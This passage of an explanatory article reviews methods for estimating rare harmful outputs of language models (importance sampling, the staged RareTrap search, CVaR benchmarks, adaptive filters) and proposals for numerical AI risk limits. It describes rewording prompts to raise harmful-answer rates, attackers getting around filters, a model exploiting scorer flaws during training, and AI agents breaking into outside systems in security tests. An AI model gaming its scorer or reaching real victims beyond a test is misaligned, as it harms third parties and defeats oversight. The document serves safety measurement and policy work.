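| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request can't distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, but the larger sample can. Importance sampling generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

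Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had Grok-3, another AI model, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a developer needs estimates for many wordings to learn much about a deployment.

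Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of the rest would be, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same question could be in both groups. Forecasting the response to a new kind of request would be harder.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also relies on an AI judge to recognize harmful answers. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason step by step before answering, although the researchers explain how to extend the method to longer conversations and reasoning models.

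A subtler problem arises if the real model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Suppose the real model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.0001, but the unsafe version gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly miss the second kind. The estimate will then be half the true value, with no sign of the error in the samples. Brute-force sampling can catch such errors for probabilities above roughly one in 10,000. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of samples.

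### Reaching extreme outputs in stages

Testers who can only send prompts and read the replies need a different method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RareTrap, which reaches a rare behaviour through a series of less rare ones.

RareTrap first defines a random prompt precisely. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small language model, the surrogate, to turn them into a string of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). Every possible prompt then has a definite probability.

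The tester sends 1,000 of these prompts to the target model, scores the replies for severity and keeps the worst 100. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more prompts, rejecting any change that makes the reply less severe than the cut-off. This gives 1,000 prompts from the worst 10%. The tester keeps the worst 100 again and repeats the process until enough replies reach the target severity. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1.

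One experiment targeted replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste a lot of computing power. For OLMo-3-7B, the cut-offs were 479 tokens and then 992, and 38.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%.

That run used 2,800 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about 11 such replies, enough for a rough estimate without any stages. The method is more useful when such replies are rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave an estimated probability of about one in 3,000 from 3,700 prompts, whereas the same number of random prompts would have produced one or two.

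The researchers tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same surrogate, the open-weight models' probability of an over-long reply ranged from about 0.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts. RareTrap and direct sampling gave consistent results in the four setups where the researchers compared them. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

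These probabilities are very weak evidence about ordinary use. Users don't write prompts by drawing random numbers, and changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's probability of an extremely repetitive reply was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they were unlike normal requests. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

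The measured behaviours, length and repetition, are easy to score but not very harmful. Using the method for dangerous advice would require a severity score that rises steadily as replies get closer to catastrophic. If replies are either harmless or catastrophic, the first 1,000 will probably all have the same score, and the tester won't know which 100 to keep.

OpenAI's more realistic approach simulates conversations like those in deployment, but according to Eshra and colleagues, it loses precision when the behaviour is rare. Testers currently have to choose between using realistic prompts and being able to measure very small probabilities.

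### Does the average hide the worst models?

Most benchmarks report an average score. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue that averages hide rare, severe failures, and they use CVaR at 95% as their main measure. They gave 11 language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, so each model's CVaR is its average score on the roughly 45 prompts where it did worst.

Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Their ratings were combined into a score h between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. The total is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four kinds, which grows quickly as any score approaches 1. Four scores of 0.5 give a total of 2.8, while one score of 0.99 and three of 0 give 4.6.

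The results don't support the claim that averages mislead:

| Model | Mean | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 |
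| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Ranking the models by mean or by CVaR gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Their means differ by only 3%, and their uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap could be due to chance.

The abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in "tail exposure and volatility", but the table has no such pair for CVaR. Any two models whose CVaRs differ at least twofold have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Abhishek and colleagues also present GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where the tail measure would change a decision. But these models rank seventh and eighth by both mean and CVaR, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero.

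The gaps between models are larger for CVaR in absolute terms, but the means vary more in relative terms. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, compared with 5 times for CVaR. CVaR is also noisier for most of the models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval extends about 7% either side of the mean but about 20% either side of the CVaR.

The two rankings agree so closely because a model that does badly on its worst prompts also has a higher average. The worst 5% of prompts contribute 0.05 × CVaR to the mean, which is 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean and 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's. CVaR could still change the ranking on another benchmark or at a much higher level, but 901 prompts are too few to look much further into the tail, since the score at 99.9% would depend on a single prompt.

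Abhishek and colleagues say their scores don't estimate real-world harm. The scores are ratings on a fixed scale, and a small constant in the formula stops each kind of harm from adding more than about 13.8 to the total, so an answer's score is capped however disastrous its consequences might be. A model can also lower its score by refusing to answer. Two of the three judges rated their own answers along with the other models', and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came first, though dropping any one judge left the ranking mostly the same.

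### Keeping the tail below a target

A developer may care more about keeping the tail below a limit than about measuring it. The 2025 study that gives the standard error formula does this by calibrating a filter against human ratings, without retraining the model.

For each of a few hundred or thousand prompts, the model writes several answers. An automatic scorer and people both rate the answers for a problem such as toxicity. A filter will keep only answers whose automatic score is below a cut-off. For each possible cut-off, the developer records each prompt's worst human rating among the answers that would get through, then calculates the CVaR of those ratings over all the prompts. Raising the cut-off lets more answers through, so this CVaR can only stay the same or rise.

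The developer adds a safety margin for sampling error to the estimated CVaR and picks the highest cut-off at which the sum stays within the target. If the margin is set for 95% confidence and there are enough prompts, the true CVaR will be within the target in about 95% of calibrations. This holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, because the guarantee is about the human ratings. A poor scorer makes the filter block more good answers.

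The margin can be large. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the target is a CVaR of 0.3 at the 95% level, and the standard deviation in the formula is 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 1.645 × 0.05/(0.05 × √1,000), or about 0.05, so the measured CVaR has to be below 0.25.

Chen and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts and that ratings have a maximum. The method also rates a refusal zero, so a model that refuses everything meets any target. That rating is reasonable for toxic jokes but less so for a medical service, where refusing to answer could hurt someone.

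Prompts change over time, sometimes because attackers are probing the filter. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use the minimization formula for CVaR to adjust the cut-off after every answer. After each loss L, the procedure updates its estimate of t. It also tightens the filter if that round's value of t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − p) was above the target and loosens it if it was below.

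The researchers prove that the CVaR of the losses over T rounds will exceed the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an opponent picks the losses. This result is strong because it assumes only that the losses have a maximum. But the constant is large. For losses between 0 and 1 at the 95% level, the bounds in the proof add up to about 114/√T, so the limit on the excess falls below 0.1 only after about 1.3 million rounds. At the 99% level, this takes about 660 million rounds. The filter may do much better in practice, since the proof covers the worst case.

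The procedure also has to observe each loss before it can adjust. This is realistic for toxicity ratings, but harm from bad code or medical advice may not appear for months. A filter that adjusts only after a loss is also of little use against accidents that must not happen even once.

Developers can also train a model to make its worst answers less harmful. Ordinary training lowers the average penalty over all answers, while tail-averse training lowers the CVaR. The simplest version trains only on the worst answers in each batch. Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way in 2024 and reported that the models avoided toxic text better and still did well at their writing tasks. At the 99% level, though, a batch of 1,000 answers provides only ten to train on. The model may also come to exploit flaws in the scorer instead of becoming safer, so a developer should test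 it afterwards with a different scorer.

### From bad outputs to losses

All of these methods measure what a model writes. To turn those measurements into a loss distribution, which describes harm to people, an analyst has to know how many people use the system, how often safeguards stop a bad output, what people do with the outputs that get through, and how much damage follows.

If a model gives out usable instructions for a poison once in 10 million queries and receives a billion queries a year, it gives them out about 100 times a year. A filter that blocks 99% of those answers leaves one a year. If one in 1,000 of the people who get the instructions carries out an attack, and each attack kills 100 people, the result is service B, with a 0.001 yearly chance of 100 deaths.

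Testing the model gives only the first number in that chain. An error in any of the others matters just as much, and most are harder to measure. The filter can be tested the same way as the model, but the share of recipients who would attack someone can't, because it depends on people.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the filter works equally well every year. Suppose that in one year out of 100, attackers find a way around it and all 100 answers get through. The chance of an attack in that year is about 10%, which adds another 0.001 to the average yearly chance and so doubles it, although the model's own failure rate hasn't changed.

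Output tests are even less informative about how bad the accidents could get. Making bad outputs less common would lower service C's exceedance curve but would not change its tail index, which depends on how far the damage spreads after the output. An extreme output can also be nearly harmless. For example, an over-long reply usually wastes only computing power.

Real incidents include every step from an AI system's action to the resulting harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These cases show that an agent's harmful action can get past a test's safeguards and reach a real victim, which can't be established by scoring outputs.

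Reported incidents involving AI agents in security tests provide some evidence about the low-severity end of the loss curve, where accidents are common enough to count. To turn the count into a frequency, an analyst would need to know how many hours the agents had run and how many similar incidents went unnoticed or unreported. Agents in security tests have different tools and instructions from agents in ordinary use, so the frequency might not apply to ordinary use.

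A handful of incidents is too few to estimate the tail index, α, precisely. With ten measured losses from a power law with an α of 1.25, the standard error would be about 0.4, so an analyst couldn't tell whether α was above 1, as it must be for expected harm to be finite. It would take about 100 incidents, all with known losses, to put the estimate two standard errors above 1.

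## Risk limits for AI in law, company policy and research

An F-N criterion limits how often accidents of a given size may happen. The main laws on advanced AI specify a size but not a frequency. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident above the severity thresholds in the table. Anterola and colleagues report the same thresholds for New York's RAISE Act, a similar law.

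| Rule | Severity | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| RAISE Act | The same | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer decides | Each developer decides |
| HSE's point for British industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |

Service B exceeds the British limit, but it would be well within the limit if the yearly chance of its accident were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. Under SB 53, the two cases differ only if one risk is "material" and the other isn't, and two lawyers could disagree about how small a chance is too small to be material.

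SB 53 doesn't forbid any level of risk either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that each violation of a developer's own framework can cost up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to avoid numerical limits, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 5,000 than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

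The EU's AI Act requires measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose models to take account of severity and probability, but sets no limit on either. It imposes extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only for identifying models that need a closer look.

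Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, explain how they will decide whether it is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. They normally judge acceptability by defining measurable tiers of model capability, with a safety margin, and they can add estimates of risk. A developer could meet these requirements with an F-N line, but also with a list of test scores.

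### Company thresholds

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or in other ways.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Some of the criteria concern risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%, but it would find no good definition of risk tolerance to copy.

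The reviewers work at SaferAI and took their criteria from an earlier framework by one of their team, so companies could reasonably dispute the exact percentages. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company could have an unpublished internal limit.

The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't contain a yearly frequency of harm either. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026, so it had no cyber threshold. Neither these three companies nor the laws above had set a numerical limit on both frequency and severity, though a smaller developer or another country may have done so.

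### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how developers use capability as a proxy for risk. A capability threshold identifies models that could cause a disaster, but it often ignores how likely the disaster is, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and how well society can defend itself. This makes it hard to tell whether the safeguards that a threshold triggers are too weak or too strong.

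Koessler and colleagues propose keeping capability thresholds but deriving them from risk thresholds. Suppose a regulator adopts the British point as a limit on added risk, so that AI may raise the yearly chance of an attack with 50 or more deaths by at most 1 in 5,000. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, AI may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. Experts then estimate which score on a test of biological or cyber skills corresponds to that increase, and that score becomes the capability threshold. If access controls keep 18 of the 20 groups away from the model, the permitted increase for each of the other two is 1 in 10,000. A developer with good controls could therefore release a more capable model.

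The developer commits to a limit before it sees the estimate, which makes it harder to declare any result acceptable afterwards. The limit doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, so the developer stays free to look for cheaper ones.

However, there is then a temptation to adjust the estimate instead. In the example, assuming 10 groups instead of 20 doubles the permitted increase, and the assumption would be hard to disprove. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. They also want the regulator to check the estimates, partly because governments know more about attackers and companies know more about models. Until the estimates improve, exceeding the limit could trigger a report to the regulator or extra tests instead of an automatic ban.

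### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to cyberattacks. They want a common minimum standard because a company with a vague threshold can release a model sooner than its competitors while claiming to be just as careful. They use expected harm to compare thresholds that companies have written in different terms, and to show how much that harm depends on who can use the model.

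They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how much harm AI would add through each kind. Their example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview:

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
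| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

For comparison, Anterola and colleagues use SB 53's figure of $1 billion. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted online access allows. They acknowledge that these results are rough. They chose the multipliers for each type of access themselves, without data, and left out AI's benefits for defenders. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from phishing, simple malware and other common attacks, about $18 billion a year would remain.

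The comparison with $1 billion has a more serious problem than rough inputs, because nearly any useful public model would exceed that limit. By the same method, a model that never completes a full attack on a company network would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it online. The limit would therefore hardly distinguish a model that is skilled at hacking from one that writes good phishing emails.

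In another way, $1 billion a year is a very loose limit. SB 53's figure is a severity threshold for one incident, and treating it as a yearly mean implies a frequency of once a year. The limit would therefore permit a $1 billion incident every year, whereas the British frequency of 1 in 5,000 would permit an expected loss of only $200,000 a year from such incidents.

The method also misses heavy tails, because it assigns one fixed cost to each kind of successful attack. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 3,000 extra successes a year at $4 million each, or $12 billion in total, so no single attack costs anywhere near $1 billion. Suppose instead that the costs follow service C's power law, with a tail index α of 1.25 and the same average. The smallest attack then costs $0.8 million, and about one in 7,400 costs more than $1 billion. There would be a billion-dollar attack about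 every two and a half years, but the expected harm would still be $12 billion a year.

If α is 0.6 or 0.7, as some studies of cyber losses suggest, an average from ordinary incidents is probably far too low. The verdict on unrestricted online access would not change, because the total is already well above $1 billion. The verdict on vetted customers is much less secure, because the total would pass $1 billion if average costs were a little over three times the assumed ones.

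Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a capability test rather than the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the common threshold would have required extra safeguards for both. OpenAI's own framework did lead to extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

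The proposed rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. But a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts.

Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there are no observed figures for the number of attempts, the chance of success or the death toll. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a limit on speed rather than expected harm, set at five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months.

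### A limit per model, per developer or for all AI

HSE's point applies to a single industrial activity. If a regulator allowed each of 100 AI systems the same 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident with 50 or more deaths, the total would be 100/5,000, and we could expect one such accident about every 50 years. To keep the total for all 100 systems at 1 in 5,000 a year, the regulator could allow each one only 1 in 500,000.

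A limit per system would also let one flaw in a shared model be counted as many small risks, like the accident split among regional services. A limit per model would count the flaw as one risk, but a developer could get a new allowance with every new model. A limit per developer would prevent this, but it wouldn't account for a weakness shared by several companies' models, and the total allowed risk would rise as more companies entered the market. It seems best to start with a limit for all advanced AI and give each developer a share that covers all its models, although existing developers would object whenever a newcomer reduced their shares.

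Banerjee and Raju would divide the allowance further, with separate risk budgets for a system's data, hardware and model. These budgets could help an operator decide what to fix, but they don't help a regulator choose the total. Banerjee and Raju also accept that a system's behaviour may not show which component is responsible for the risk.

The regulator also has to decide which harms count toward the same limit. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The aviation regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which keeps the total about the same but lets a launch company accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from gas. For AI, a single limit for cyberattacks, biological attacks and accidents would allow the same trade-offs. Separate limits would each have to be stricter than the combined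 one to keep the same total.

Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but note that someone might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help. A yearly frequency could still include such an attack if the regulator counted it in the year it happened and traced it back to the earlier model.

### Added risk and its baseline

Many of the attacks that AI could assist would also happen without it, so a limit has to be measured against the risk without AI. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anterola and colleagues instead sketch a future biological threshold that would apply when AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by some factor, such as two. But doubling a one-in-100 chance adds 10,000 times as much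 risk as doubling a one-in-a-million chance.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers compare a new model's risk with that of their own previous model, some with that of competitors' models, and others with an earlier state of the world. Moving the baseline forward with each release can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose a regulator lets each model add at most 1 in 5,000 to the previous model's annual risk, and ten models in a row each add 1 in 10,000. Each release uses half its allowance, but together they add 1 in 1,000, five times the limit for a single release.

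Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models creates another problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models and an attacker could use either, withdrawing only one wouldn't make anyone safer. Each company could truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although the two together add a lot.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. OpenAI's biological threshold uses one, comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. The regulator could estimate the combined effect of all current models against that baseline and divide the responsibility among developers. The estimate would get harder every year, since nobody can observe what 2030 would have been like with only the tools of 2021. Even so, a rough estimate of the combined effect is better than a precise estimate that resets to zero with each release.

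### The largest toll and the slope

SB 53's threshold starts just above 50 deaths, while Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19. One line could cover both, but the permitted frequencies soon become tiny. Both lines in this table go through the British point:

| Deaths | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
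| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 10^20 |

No test could show that a system meets the limits in the last two rows, and expert judgement isn't much help with a chance of 1 in 2 trillion. The line should therefore stop at a death toll for which experts can still give reasons for their estimates, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. Larger accidents would still count towards the frequency at that toll. But if the line stops at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills a billion people counts the same as one that kills 1,000. A regulator that wants to distinguish between them needs a separate rule for the largest disasters, such as requiring particular safeguards for any model that could plausibly cause one.

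Existing limits offer little guidance on how high to set an F-N line for AI, because a regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit within a wide range. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

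For AI, an F-N line with a slope of 1 is easier to defend than one with a slope of 2. It doesn't depend on a public aversion to large accidents, for which the evidence is weak, and it gives companies less reason to split one accident among several services. But if harm from AI has a tail index below 1, this line also needs a cut-off, as the Dutch line did for service C.

### Who should choose

Developers earn the revenue from a risky model, while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators should set risk limits, and companies should do so only until regulators act. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere instead of calculating them.

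The shipping industry is an exception. Its regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit for each death it risks and applied the same ratio to ships, using company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that others can use for free. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that cost-benefit analysis can handle such public goods when uncertainty is high. A calculation could inform a limit for AI, but setting one would probably also require a political decision, as the British limit did.

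It is less clear which politicians should make that decision. US nuclear rules on risks to groups cover people within 50 miles of a plant. An AI-assisted attack could kill people anywhere, so a limit set by California would also determine the risk to people in Kenya or Peru, who have no vote there. An international agreement would be fairer but would take much longer to reach, and a national limit seems better than none in the meantime.

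### The objection of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that a limit like 1 in 5,000 implies more knowledge than anyone has, because the estimates are so rough. A company could also present a precise-looking guess as proof of safety.

The reply is that a capability threshold already implies a limit on risk, although nobody has written it down. In the earlier example with 20 groups, suppose a developer releases a model with a test score that experts think corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 increase in each group's chance of success. The developer has then accepted an added yearly risk of 1 in 50, even if nobody calculated it. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes it obvious when a company later weakens it.

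Thresholds without numbers aren't necessarily easier to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model crosses its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added that many existing models already give the "significant help" described in its upper threshold, if that phrase is read literally, so it planned to revise the wording.

The reply is a sound defence of stating a limit, because a limit is a choice and can be exact even when no one can measure the risk exactly. It doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and claiming that a model's risk is 1 in 5,100, just inside the limit, would still be false precision.

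A regulator can avoid such claims by comparing the whole range of credible estimates with the limit. If the estimates for a model run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, the model may or may not meet a limit of 1 in 5,000. The regulator then needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the developer must add safeguards or find better evidence before release, but if the regulator bears it, the model goes on sale. With ranges this wide, that choice could affect more releases than changing the limit by a factor of two or three.
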